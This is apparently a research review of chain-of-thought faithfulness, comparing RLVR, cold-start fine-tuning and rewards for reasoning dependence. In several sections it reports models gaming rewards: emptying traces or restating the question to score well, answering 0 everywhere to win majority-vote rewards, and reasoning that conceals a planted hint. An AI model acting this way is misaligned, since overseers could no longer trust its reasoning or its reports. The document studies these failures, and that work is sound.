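One of the puzzles asks for a 2 × 2 matrix to be rotated 810 degrees clockwise. A model trained by RLVR alone wrote that this equals a 90-degree rotation and that one can transpose the matrix and reverse the order of the rows. It never wrote down a matrix, so a verifier that can't see the question has no matrix to rotate. The method is also wrong, since it rotates the matrix anticlockwise. Another model wrote out the transposed matrix and then reversed each row. A verifier can finish that calculation without seeing the question.

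Their verifier was OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. Its scores correlated at 0.97 with those from gpt-4.1-mini, so the choice between these two related models makes little difference.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, call this property completeness, because the trace contains everything in the question that bears on the answer. Completeness differs from dependence, because a model could write out a complete solution and ignore it. It also differs from validity, because the formula compares the verifier's two answers with each other, not with the correct answer. A clearly written mistake can therefore score 1. Applied literally, the formula would also give a score of 1 to a trace so empty that the verifier found no answer either time, although the vague traces in the experiments mostly scored near 0.

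### Reinforcement learning alone

The puzzles come from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers. Yu and colleagues chose 40 kinds of puzzle that their main student, the chat model Qwen2.5-3B, sometimes but not always solved. They trained it on 20,000 problems of each kind, allowed up to 1,024 tokens for reasoning, and based the reward only on the answer.

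Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1. Some traces had shrunk to almost nothing. On futoshiki, a puzzle in which the player fills a grid with numbers that obey "greater than" signs, the whole trace was a statement that the player needs to solve the puzzle to find the correct numbers. A model from another family, Llama-3.2-3B, ended up writing "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the instructions.

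Yu and colleagues infer from the low scores that the model had settled on its answer before it began to write. That is plausible for traces with so little content, but the answer staying the same when a trace is cut short does not establish it.

They also trained the same model to answer immediately, with no trace. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this worked about as well as training with reasoning, averaging five percentage points better. On tasks where at least one measure ended high, training with reasoning was 18 points more accurate. The two measures thus separate traces that help from traces that don't, which is good evidence that they capture a real property of the traces.

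Tasks that started with higher values on either measure tended to end with higher values on that measure. Across the 40 tasks, the rank correlation between starting and final values was 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. One would expect this if the reward strengthens whichever route to the answer already works better, as in the comparison between using a written product and guessing a remainder directly. But other features of a task could also keep its scores high or low throughout, so the correlations do not prove this explanation.

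Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Both also rose when Yu and colleagues trained the model on the hardest problems in MATH. Accuracy went from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) reports that RLVR strengthened the causal link between reasoning and answer, and that this link was deficient in distilled models. RLVR can evidently make a model's answer depend on its reasoning, but it does not do so on every task.

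A printed trace from the MATH run shows why neither measure can establish that reasoning is valid. The problem asks for the area between *y* = |*x*| and *y* = 3 − |*x*|, which is a square with an area of 4.5. After training, the model wrongly describes the region as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5. That triangle's area is also 4.5, so the trace earns the reward. Yu and colleagues correctly present it as an example of reasoning that has become clearer and more detailed.

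### Hard tasks with decorative reasoning

The model may have ignored its reasoning because the puzzles were too easy to need any. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that a model depends more on its reasoning when tasks are harder for it. They took traces that had led Gemma-2-9B to correct answers, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on grade-school maths, where the model normally got 86.5% of questions right, and in 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, where it normally got 57.9% right. The gap was wider when they held the type of error fixed. Changing a number led to wrong answers in 64.5% of continuations on the multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard.

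But difficulty cannot fully explain this. On the eight tasks that Yu and colleagues chose for their next experiment, RLVR alone brought the model to only about 30% accuracy, and its traces were still decorative. These tasks were hard for the model, and reasoning would have helped, since it did far better after learning to write better traces. Training without reasoning had matched training with reasoning because the model's own reasoning was useless.

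The two findings are consistent because Jia and Mu kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with several steps of reasoning, so it could already write traces worth following on those questions. It seems that a model's answers come to depend on its reasoning only if the model needs the intermediate steps and can write useful ones.

### Two to 512 traces from a stronger model

Yu and colleagues suspected that the useful traces were so unlike the model's usual writing that it would almost never produce one by chance, which would leave reinforcement learning nothing to strengthen. They tested this with a small cold start on eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero. The tasks were to rotate a matrix, apply a list of edits to a matrix, find each cell's distance to the nearest zero, count the ones in a binary number, do arithmetic on hexadecimal numbers, and solve small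 sudokus, futoshiki grids and Go problems.

Yu and colleagues used SFT to train the student, again Qwen2.5-3B, on 2, 8, 64 or 512 traces written by OpenAI's o3-mini, then applied the same reinforcement learning as before. They left the final answer out of the SFT target to teach a way of working rather than the answers. The table gives the approximate values at the end of reinforcement learning.

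| Traces copied first | Causal importance | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 | – |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.5–0.63 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.5–0.63 |

Without copied traces, causal importance fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 during reinforcement learning, and sufficiency fell from about 0.2. Both rose when the model had first copied expert traces (a cold start), so copying reversed the effect of the same reward. Eight or fewer traces were enough to do this. Increasing the number from 64 to 512 made the model's traces more complete but did not make its answers depend on them more. In the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, 8 or 64 traces also raised both measures.

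Scores on the eight tasks stayed low in the run without copied traces and rose with the number of traces. Luck would not explain this pattern. It might have raised some scores in a second run, because the tasks were selected for their low scores.

This is nearly the reverse of what happened to the chess student trained on best moves, and the SFT data may explain why. That student's data consisted mostly of direct answers, while every example for this one included a trace. By the earlier calculation, a cold start on traces makes the written steps correct more often, so using them yields more reward than guessing.

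### What the student may have copied

The instructions to o3-mini were to write clear intermediate steps from which a student could learn the task, and they included the sentence "Make sure a verifier can follow the reasoning process". Sufficiency measures almost exactly that. Some of the rise in sufficiency therefore comes from copying traces written to pass such a test, and other kinds of traces might raise it much less. The obvious comparison would be a model's ordinary long reasoning, which includes abandoned attempts and changes of approach.

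o3-mini also does its own reasoning out of sight before it replies. The traces are thus explanations, probably written after it had solved the problem. In the web-browsing experiment of Lù and Reddy, a student learned badly from a teacher that may have done more of its work silently. Here the explanations did no such damage, perhaps because the prompt had o3-mini put every intermediate result on the page.

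Training text that leaves out the separate answer usually still contains the answer, because a worked solution usually ends with its result. The student may have learned to finish its trace with the answer and then repeat it. That habit alone would raise causal importance, because the answer would become likely only near the end of the trace. It would not raise sufficiency in the same way, because Yu and colleagues delete exact copies of the answer before the verifier reads the trace.

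The example Yu and colleagues print leaves this possibility open. After learning to copy 64 traces and then training with reinforcement learning, the student edits a matrix step by step. It reverses the rows, crops the result and gets 5 8 for the first row and 6 7 for the second, but then writes the finished matrix with 5 5 as its first row. The trace is far more informative than a restatement of the task, but its last line does not match the step before. Editing an intermediate matrix would show which of the two the student uses, but Yu and colleagues only cut traces short.

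The student's accuracy rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63%, which is stronger evidence that the steps matter. A student that only moved its guess from the answer into the last line of the trace would score higher on causal importance but solve no more puzzles. Some of the gain could still come from what SFT taught the student about the tasks rather than from its use of the trace, because no matching run trained it on 512 answers without reasoning.

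### Rewarding the two measures directly

A developer without a stronger teacher could instead reward the properties themselves. Yu and colleagues tried adding either measure to the usual reward for a correct answer:

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{SR} \qquad\text{or}\qquad r = r_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,\mathrm{CIR}.$$

To save computation, they estimated causal importance from ten cut points per trace. The best weights they found were α = 1 and β = 1. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other too, and final accuracy was about the same as with the answer reward alone. Three further causal importance runs with β = 0.8 confirmed this, although accuracy rose more slowly at first. They could not afford to repeat the sufficiency runs, which send every trace to a commercial verifier.

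The sufficiency reward has a loophole. If the trace repeats the question, the verifier can solve the problem from the trace alone and will give the same answer both times, whatever reasoning follows. Yu and colleagues therefore rescored the traces with a stricter version that also removes paraphrases of the question. The gains persisted, so repetition alone does not explain them. The other limits remain, because the stricter version still checks for agreement, not truth. It may also score some good traces too low, since working through a matrix puzzle usually means writing down the matrix.

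Another problem is that the formula adds the bonus even to wrong attempts. With a weight of 1, a wrong answer with a sufficiency of 1 earns as much as a right answer with a sufficiency of 0. On tasks where the student almost never succeeds, the bonus is nearly all it can earn. One printed trace suggests what this can produce. The puzzle asks for the fewest swaps that make a string of ones and zeros alternate. A student rewarded for causal importance announces a standard programming method, lists 39 apparently arbitrary numbers such as 992, 210 and 689, and concludes that the answer is 557. Nobody could predict that answer from the first half of the trace, so the trace could score very well.

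### When the reward empties the trace

*CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried both rewards on another student, Gemma-3-4B, and gave the bonus only for correct answers. The model was trained on two ReasoningGym tasks, one about family and social relations and the other about filling in a grid of numbers, then tested on those two and five others. The paper also tried its own reward, which compares the trace with scrambled copies of itself. In the table, an informative step is one that a language-model judge found useful.

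| Reward | Accuracy, trained tasks (%) | Accuracy, new tasks (%) | Tokens per trace | Informative steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0 | 37.0 | 1,331 | – |
| Answer only | 34.5 | 41.8 | 1,890 | 52 |
| Answer and causal importance | 32.5 | 34.2 | 316 | 31 |
| Answer and sufficiency | 31.0 | 43.8 | – | – |
| Answer and order of steps | 34.5 | 46.8 | 1,762 | 54 |

On the tasks used in training, the causal-importance reward reduced accuracy only slightly, as in the original study. But it cut the traces to a sixth of their length, and only 30% of them included an explicit derivation of the answer. Yu, Chen and colleagues explain that a student can earn this reward by leaving out useful information, because if no part of the trace reveals the answer, truncating it at any point makes the answer less likely. The loss of accuracy on new tasks is less certain than the shortening,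 because in a run trained only on the number grids, the same reward beat the answer-only reward by 43.4% to 39.2%.

The original study had found the opposite: both rewards led to more concrete steps and more calculations. The models' different starting points may explain this. With the answer reward alone, Qwen2.5-3B often just restated the task in a sentence or two, so it had little to remove and could raise its score only by adding reasoning that the answer depended on. Gemma wrote long traces, and deleting the parts that hinted at the answer was probably easier than making the answer depend on them.

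The scrambling reward avoids this by keeping every step and changing only the order. If ℓ(*s*) is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after trace *s*, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are two scrambled copies, the score is

$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{\ell(s_1)+\ell(s_2)}{2}.$$

It did best on accuracy, but it is a weaker test of dependence than it appears. A frozen copy of the model from before training computes these probabilities, so a high score shows that the order of the steps affects the frozen copy's predictions, but it doesn't show that the trained student uses the steps. The student trained this way also followed planted wrong hints 22% of the time, compared with 14% for one rewarded for answers alone.

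Removing reasoning can also change an answer because the model has a different default without it. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. Before this training, the model without a trace spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23% with a trace. Removing the trace can therefore change its decision from silence to speech, whatever the trace said. Mendi and Bent added a 30% bonus to the reward for correct decisions that changed when they cut the trace short, but this did not improve the decisions by more than the normal variation between runs.

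Measures of dependence and disclosure can also rank models differently without either being wrong. Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with the 14-billion-parameter student distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and the distilled student in 54.3%, yet hiding the trace changed the distilled student's answer probabilities more. Jia and colleagues treat this as a ranking error in the dependence measure. The two results could equally reflect different properties, which would agree with Lewis-Lim and colleagues' finding that distilled students can rely heavily on traces that omit what influenced them.

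Whether rewarding reasoning conflicts with rewarding correct answers also seems to vary. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut a model's trace short, had three other models continue it, and rewarded the original model when they reached its answer. Combining this reward with one for correct answers left Qwen3-14B less accurate on three of four tests than it was before training. They got better results by using reinforcement learning to reward agreement between the models, then running SFT separately on correct answers alone. Jia and colleagues leave the reward unchanged. In one version, they stop the answer from drawing directly on the question while they compute each update, so the model can improve its answers only through the trace.

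These experiments used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Hase and Potts (2026) trained models with up to 235 billion parameters in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, but they trained them to write traces that help a reader predict the model's other answers, which is a different property from dependence.

### Were the traces out of reach?

The cold-start experiment comes close to testing whether reinforcement learning can turn copied reasoning into reasoning the student uses, but it does not test what happens when the student cannot follow what it copies. Two or eight traces cannot teach a model to handle matrices or binary numbers. If so few were enough to reverse the effect of reinforcement learning, the student could probably already do many of the steps and had not been writing them down. The instructions given to o3-mini also favored reasoning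 the student could follow, since they asked for steps small enough to learn from.

Yu and colleagues describe the useful traces as lying outside the student's distribution, meaning the student was unlikely to write them. It may still have been able to work them out. For example, a three-billion-parameter model might almost never list every intermediate matrix unprompted, yet be able to produce each one from the one before.

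Separating the two would require sets of traces that match in number, length and style but differ in step size. For the matrix puzzles, one set could show the matrix after every edit, and another could describe the edits but show only the final matrix. A student that copied the second set would have to make all the edits in one step, so the matrix it wrote would often be wrong. Going by the earlier calculation with the written product, reinforcement learning would then either teach the student to ignore the trace or favour attempts in which it happened to write out the missing matrices. No experiment has yet varied step size in this way and measured dependence on the trace before and after reinforcement learning.

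## When copied reasoning helps later reinforcement learning and when it hinders it

After copying a few dozen reasoning traces, a small puzzle-solving model came to depend more on its reasoning during reinforcement learning and solved more puzzles. Other researchers have tried such cold starts with thousands of traces, on mathematics and on questions about pictures and videos, and have measured mainly accuracy. Some of their models then learned far more from reinforcement learning, but others ended up worse than if they had copied nothing.

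### How soon the reward stops rising

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen and Llama models by RLVR on as few as eight problems and recorded the average reward at every update. They say that training saturates at the first update where the average reward comes within 1% of the highest value in the whole run:

$$t_{\text{sat}} = \min\Big\{t \le T-50 \;:\; \bar r_t \ge 0.99 \max_{1\le s\le T} \bar r_s\Big\}.$$

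Here $\bar r_t$ is the average reward at update *t*, and each run lasted *T* = 496 updates. After saturation, the model can learn little more from the training problems.

When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained with reinforcement learning on eight maths problems, its reward levelled off at update 55. By then its MATH-500 score had risen 10.8 points, and it did not improve further. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had already been trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematics, levelled off at update 302 and gained 29.7 points. Rahman and colleagues conclude that a long rise in reward is associated with learning that carries over to new problems, and a short rise with memorising.

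The comparison is uneven, though, because the Llama model had been instruction-tuned and the Qwen models had not, so some of Qwen's larger gain may come from learning the answer format. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B also saturated much earlier than the maths version, at update 170. It gained at least as much on MATH-500 but less on two other tests.

To find out why Llama learned so little, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 judge whether the reasoning in each response logically supported its answer, regardless of whether the answer was correct. They call this faithfulness, but it covers only one part of validity and does not show whether the model used the reasoning. On maths, Llama's reasoning supported its correct answers much less often than Qwen's did.

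Rahman and colleagues treat reasoning that only weakly supports the answers as a cause of fast saturation, but it could also be a result, because a model that has memorised eight answers will be right whatever reasoning it writes first. On science problems, all the models' reasoning supported their answers at high rates, yet Llama still saturated at update 61. Each measurement also used only eight problems, with 16 responses to each.

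### Long traces, with and without more mathematics

Rahman and colleagues ran a stronger test by changing Llama-3.2-3B before reinforcement learning, in a 2×2 design. They left one copy of the base model unchanged and continued pretraining the other on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned each copy on the same 43,500 maths problems, once with long traces followed by solutions and once with the solutions alone. They kept only traces that had correct final answers and fitted within 8,192 tokens.

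The solutions included reasoning steps as well as answers. In the printed example, the long version begins "Okay, so I need to find the limit" and contains the exploration that leads to a method. A tidy five-step solution follows. The student trained on solutions alone saw only those five steps. The experiment therefore compares exploratory reasoning with polished reasoning, much like Wei and Kim's comparison of full searches with shortest paths.

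All four students then went through reinforcement learning with three kinds of weak reward:

- Scarce data: the model trains on eight problems with correct answers.
- Noisy rewards: for 70% of the problems, the answer key contains the model's own most common mistake.
- Majority vote: there is no answer key. The model attempts each problem 16 times, and training rewards the attempts that agree with the most common answer.

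Using majority vote as the reward can go badly wrong. In an earlier run, Qwen2.5-3B learned to answer 0 to every science question. When asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams but still answered 0, and its reasoning had no influence on the answer. It earned the full reward because all its attempts agreed on 0.

Rahman and colleagues plot the results of the 2×2 experiment and describe them as follows.

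| Starting model | SFT data | Scarce data | Majority vote | Noisy rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original base | Solutions | No real gain | No real gain | No real gain |
| Original base | Long traces | Modest gain | Modest gain | No real gain |
| More mathematics | Solutions | No real gain | No real gain | Modest gain |
| More mathematics | Long traces | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |

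Copying long traces also delayed saturation and made the reasoning support the answers more often. The student trained on both the extra mathematics and the long traces scored highest on this second measure. This is the study's best evidence that copied reasoning can prepare a model for reinforcement learning.

The most important result is the difference between the second and fourth rows. The same traces helped much more after the extra mathematics training, which had done little by itself. This suggests that what a student can learn from a trace depends on what it already knows. The extra training may have let the student work out more of the steps, but Rahman and colleagues did not test either copy on individual steps. It may also have raised the share of attempts that succeeded, which would give reinforcement learning more to strengthen.

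Their reference result for the instruction-tuned Llama is puzzling. They report that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the model in any of the three settings, but in their earlier runs it had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500 from eight problems. The later runs allowed responses of 8,192 tokens instead of 2,048, which may have mattered, but the discrepancy makes that baseline less reliable.

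### A teacher that could not see the picture

The opposite result comes from vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SFT or RL?* that copying a stronger model gives these models "pseudo reasoning paths", text that resembles the reasoning of a model trained by reinforcement learning but is often long, hesitant, uninformative or wrong.

Their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, cannot process images, so they built its traces in several stages. They collected pictures and questions from nine existing datasets. For most of these, GPT-4o described each picture in words, and R1 reasoned about the question from the description. GPT-3.5 then removed phrases that revealed R1 was working from a description, such as references to "the caption", and another model discarded traces with wrong answers. This left 126,413 examples for SFT. They set aside 25,195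 others for reinforcement learning, mostly ones where R1 had reconsidered its reasoning, which they took as a sign of difficulty.

R1 therefore had information that the student had to find in the picture, such as the number of objects. For some computer-generated scenes, it also received the instructions for drawing them. This is Gao's problem of a teacher with extra information. Chen and colleagues also froze the part of the student that processes images during SFT, so copying could not improve its vision. They did not test this explanation.

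Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone sharply lowered test scores. Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 31.8% on six tests of visual mathematics and logic before training, 21.6% after training on 25,000 traces, and 12.7% after training on all 126,413. Training on a separate set of 55,000 traces in which R1 reconsidered its work gave an average of 21.3%.

Reinforcement learning did not repair the damage. The next table shows two versions of Qwen2-VL-7B, with 25,000 traces in the cold start.

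| Average accuracy in % | Before training | Reinforcement learning alone | SFT, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned version | 28.8 | 32.5 | 19.8 |
| Base version | – | 30.7 | 25.7 |

A smaller cold start also hurt performance. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B with 5,000 traces, Chen and colleagues report an average drop of 13.5% compared with reinforcement learning alone, and 10,000 traces were hardly better. The model given 10,000 traces began with a higher reward than the model without a cold start, about 0.20 compared with 0.05, because it had already trained on similar questions. But it finished at about 0.35, while the other model reached about 0.5. Chen and colleagues infer that copying narrows what the model tries. However, their main reinforcement learning runs lasted only 49 steps, which gave a model harmed by the cold start little time to recover.

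Their choice of traces may have made matters worse. For the smaller cold starts, they picked the traces that were least predictable to two Qwen models, on the theory that harder examples teach more. This meant choosing the reasoning furthest from what the student would write itself, and Chandra and colleagues' experiments suggest that such text is harder to learn from.

In *VideoAuto-R1*, Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with questions about videos. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one only on an existing set of video reasoning traces, one only by reinforcement learning, and one on the traces and then by reinforcement learning.

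| Accuracy in % | VideoMME | MVBench | VideoMMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.0 | 67.1 | 54.7 |
| SFT on traces | 60.1 | 64.0 | 53.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 66.1 | 71.2 | 56.4 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 61.7 | 64.3 | 53.5 |

The cold start lowered the starting point and, on MVBench, also reduced the gain from reinforcement learning, from 4.1 points for the original model to 0.3 for the fine-tuned one. On VideoMME, reinforcement learning recovered 1.6 of the 5.9 points lost during SFT. Liu and colleagues blame low-quality traces, but they did not test better ones.

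### The same kind of student with different traces

Yu, He and colleagues (2025) defend the cold start in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained four Qwen vision-language models on about 50,000 traces, then by reinforcement learning on about 30,000 problems from the same source. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem, and DAPO, a variant that skips problems where all attempts succeed or all fail. In the table, the score before each arrow is for reinforcement learning alone, and the score after it includes the cold start.

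| Average accuracy in % | Before training | SFT alone | GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 → 34.7 | 31.0 → 38.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 → 50.2 | 47.0 → 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 → 51.2 | 49.7 → 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 → 55.2 | 56.0 → 55.9 |

The SFT cold start helped in seven of the eight comparisons. With DAPO, its benefit shrank steadily from seven points to zero as the starting model got stronger. With GRPO, the trend was less regular, but the strongest model again gained least. Yu and colleagues attribute this pattern to weak models needing SFT to produce their first successes, which strong models can produce without it.

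Qwen2.5-VL-7B may have gained so little simply because it was one of the two teachers, so some of the traces in its cold start were its own. The students with a cold start also received more training in total than those without one.

The reassessment and Chen and colleagues' study both trained Qwen2-VL-7B with GRPO and tested it on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the cold start lowered the instruction-tuned model's final score from 59.6% to 43.7%, and the base model's from 59.3% to 49.5%. In the reassessment, it raised the score from 61.9% to 68.7%. The student's size and general ability cannot explain the difference, so the traces are the most likely cause.

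The traces differed in at least three ways. Yu and colleagues used teachers that could see the pictures. The teachers also came from the same Qwen family as the students, so their style was more familiar to the students. The reassessment did not select the traces that were hardest for students to predict. The training problems and settings also differed, so the comparison does not show which change mattered most.

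Yu and colleagues separately tested the effect of how familiar the traces were. Students trained on traces from other sources lost more accuracy on general visual tests than students trained on traces from the Qwen family. This fits the explanation, but it concerns what a model forgets during SFT, and they did not go on to train those students with reinforcement learning.

They also found that when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO alone, its reward kept rising after its accuracy on new problems had begun to fall. Students given a cold start earned less reward in training but usually did better on the tests. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, however, lower reward went with lower accuracy, so a developer watching only the reward could not have told the useful cold start from the harmful one.

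### Wrong traces and shuffled traces

If trace quality matters, it would help to know which faults reinforcement learning can correct. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of damaged traces on puzzles. They first used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B on each of eight puzzles, then collected the traces these copies wrote on new problems. They split the traces into those with right answers and those with wrong ones, and used each set as a cold start for fresh copies of the original model.

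After reinforcement learning, the two sets had similar effects on every task but one. When the 7-billion-parameter version was checked on Countdown, the two kinds of cold start ended at 37.5% and 40.5%. Chandra and colleagues had already found that students can learn from wrong-answer traces without any reinforcement learning, partly because many of the steps are correct. The same may be true here. All the traces came from a further-trained copy of the student, so the experiment provides little evidence about copying a much stronger teacher.

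Training on shuffled data, by contrast, left the student with little improvement from reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues took well-formed traces written by a program and assigned them to the wrong questions. On Countdown and on ARC-1D, which asks for the rule that transforms a row of coloured cells, the reward rose only slightly in the first 60 to 80 updates and then stalled. In one response, the student reaches 933 and writes "This matches the problem statement", then submits a different calculation that wrongly uses 36 twice. It has learned to copy the wording of a solution, but not to connect its answer to its calculation.

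By contrast, the maze models of Valmeekam and colleagues did well after training on search logs from other mazes, probably because each log was still followed by the correct path for the maze in the prompt. Cai and colleagues moved each trace together with its answer, so their students learned to answer a different question from the one in the prompt. Such a student is rarely right by chance, which leaves reinforcement learning with almost nothing to reward. The experiment shows that a cold start must preserve some link between questions and answers, but it does not isolate the effect of an irrelevant trace.

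Correct traces can be harmful too. Cai and colleagues wrote programs that solve three of the puzzles and describe the solution, including a chosen number of wrong turns that the trace later corrects. All scores in the table are for Qwen2.5-3B after reinforcement learning.

| Accuracy in % | Countdown | ARC-1D | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cold start | 47.9 | 23.4 | 0.0 |
| No wrong turns | 38.9 | 90.1 | 14.4 |
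| One wrong turn | 69.7 | 86.9 | 0.0 |
| Two wrong turns (five for Sudoku) | 60.8 | 86.1 | 28.9 |
| Three wrong turns (ten for Sudoku) | 32.4 | 84.8 | 0.0 |

On Countdown, training on flawless traces lowered the student's score by nine points compared with using no traces, while training on traces with a single wrong step raised it by 22 points. A flawless Countdown solution omits the program's search for the right numbers, so the student gets no practice at recovering from a bad choice. Wrong steps add little on ARC-1D, because its traces state a rule in words that the student can carry out.

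Adding more wrong turns sometimes lowered the score, which fell to 32.4% on Countdown. The Sudoku scores jump between zero and 28.9%, which suggests unstable training more than a smooth effect of the number of wrong turns. But one wrong turn also beat none on Countdown in three other models, including a Llama model.

On tasks with a fixed procedure, the quality of individual traces may matter much less. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether two figures in a company's financial documents refer to the same fact. For example, a table and a paragraph in a mining company's annual report may both give its number of treasury shares. The model has to find each figure, work out what it measures, match the names and dates, and then compare the two figures. These steps are the same for every question.

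Professional annotators wrote reasoning for 10,000 examples. Pang and colleagues found that using a tenth as many, or randomly corrupting a quarter of them, made very little difference after SFT and RLVR. They conclude that the student mainly learns the procedure. This conclusion is reasonable for this task because three-quarters of the examples still showed every step correctly. They do not extend the claim to mathematics or programming, where each problem can need a different approach.

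They also had a language model write the reasoning, with instructions to follow the fixed procedure. Training the student on this reasoning worked about as well as training it on ten times as many human examples, and better than training it on the long internal reasoning of a stronger model, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen.

### Why the results conflict

The Llama and vision-language results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies used different baselines. Rahman and colleagues compared long traces with polished solutions, and trained every version of the base Llama model on one or the other. Chen and colleagues compared SFT on traces with no SFT. Copying long traces could therefore work better than copying solutions but worse than no SFT.

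The choice of baseline also explains why a capable student can seem to gain both more and less from a cold start. Its benefit is a difference between two accuracies:

$$\text{benefit} = A_{\text{SFT, then RL}} - A_{\text{RL alone}}.$$

A student that knows more can follow more of the copied reasoning, which raises the first term, but it also succeeds more often without help, which raises the second. Extra mathematics training made long traces much more useful to Llama, but Rahman and colleagues did not measure the second term for either base version. In the reassessment's Qwen models, the second term rose faster than the first, and the benefit shrank.

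The effect also depends on what the model has already learned. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the cold start lowered the instruction-tuned model's score by 12.7 points and the base model's by only 5.0. SFT can overwrite useful habits that an instruction-tuned model already has. A base model may first need to learn how to give an answer in the required form, which is why Rahman and colleagues used an instruction-tuned Llama in their first experiments.

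Whether reasoning helps also depends on the subject of the questions. Unlike a maths problem stated in text, which contains everything the student needs, a question about a video requires the student to see what happens. Liu and colleagues tested three existing video models with and without written reasoning. On VideoMME, a general test of video understanding, all three were 0.3 to 2.1 points more accurate without it. On VideoMMMU, which includes lectures on science, reasoning improved the accuracy of all three by 1.0 to 3.4 points.

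In one example, a model watches a ballet and has to name the last move. Without reasoning, it correctly answers that the dancers kneel and lean back. When it reasons first, it wrongly describes a leap at the end and gives that as its answer. Here the reasoning very likely influenced the answer and made it wrong. Training a model to describe more of what it sees gives it more chances to make such mistakes, even if reinforcement learning later rewards correct answers.

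### Accuracy and dependence

None of these cold-start experiments tested whether the final student's answers depended on its reasoning. A cold start can raise accuracy without increasing that dependence, by teaching facts, an answer format or a better first guess. It can also lower accuracy by making the student rely on steps it gets wrong, as in the multiplication example.

*VideoAuto-R1* shows that a model can become much more accurate on a task without relying on the reasoning it writes. Liu and colleagues trained their main model by reinforcement learning, without first fine-tuning it on example reasoning. It learned to give an answer, write its reasoning and then answer again, with rewards for both answers. On ActivityNet, where the task is to find when an event happens in a video, training raised the average overlap between the model's time span and the correct one from 26.9% to 47.6%.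 The answers before and after the reasoning scored the same on every measure, so the reasoning contributed nothing to the improvement. On VideoMMMU, the same model answered 54.6% of questions correctly before reasoning and 58.7% after it.

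## Whether the reasoning admits what moved the answer, stage by stage in training

Some models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 seemed to base their answers on reasoning that was influenced by a planted cue but never mentioned it. A model may therefore come to depend more on its reasoning during training without mentioning more of what influenced its answers.

Researchers can follow this openness through training by planting hints that name a wrong option and calculating two rates:

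$$\text{follow rate} = \frac{\text{runs that end in the hinted option}}{\text{all runs}}, \qquad \text{concealment} = \frac{\text{followed hints the trace does not acknowledge}}{\text{all followed hints}}.$$

If a model gives the hinted option in 20 of 100 runs, and 8 of those 20 traces never acknowledge the hint, the follow rate is 0.20 and concealment is 0.40. Running the same questions without the hint shows how often the model would have picked that option anyway.

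### Four checkpoints of OLMo 3

Most developers release only the finished model, but the Allen Institute for AI also published the intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo 3 models. Arav Dhoot used them to look for the training stage at which the reasoning starts to conceal what moved the answer, and posted the results on the forum LessWrong in July 2026. Dhoot, Hao and Roe gave a fuller account that October in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026).

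The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model was tested at four stages of training. The first was the pretrained model, which had only learned to continue text. The second came after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which taught it to copy reasoning traces. For the 7-billion-parameter version, these were about 2.3 million traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). The third came after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour one over the other. Here each pair contained reasoning from a strong model and reasoning from a weak one, according to *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026). The fourth came after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

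Dhoot and colleagues took questions from MMLU-Pro, kept those that every checkpoint answered correctly at least half the time without a hint, and chose the 100 hardest of these. Each checkpoint answered each question 20 times. The hint was a block of metadata in which one field gave a wrong letter as the answer and another gave a success rate of 0.73. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged whether the traces acknowledged the hint.

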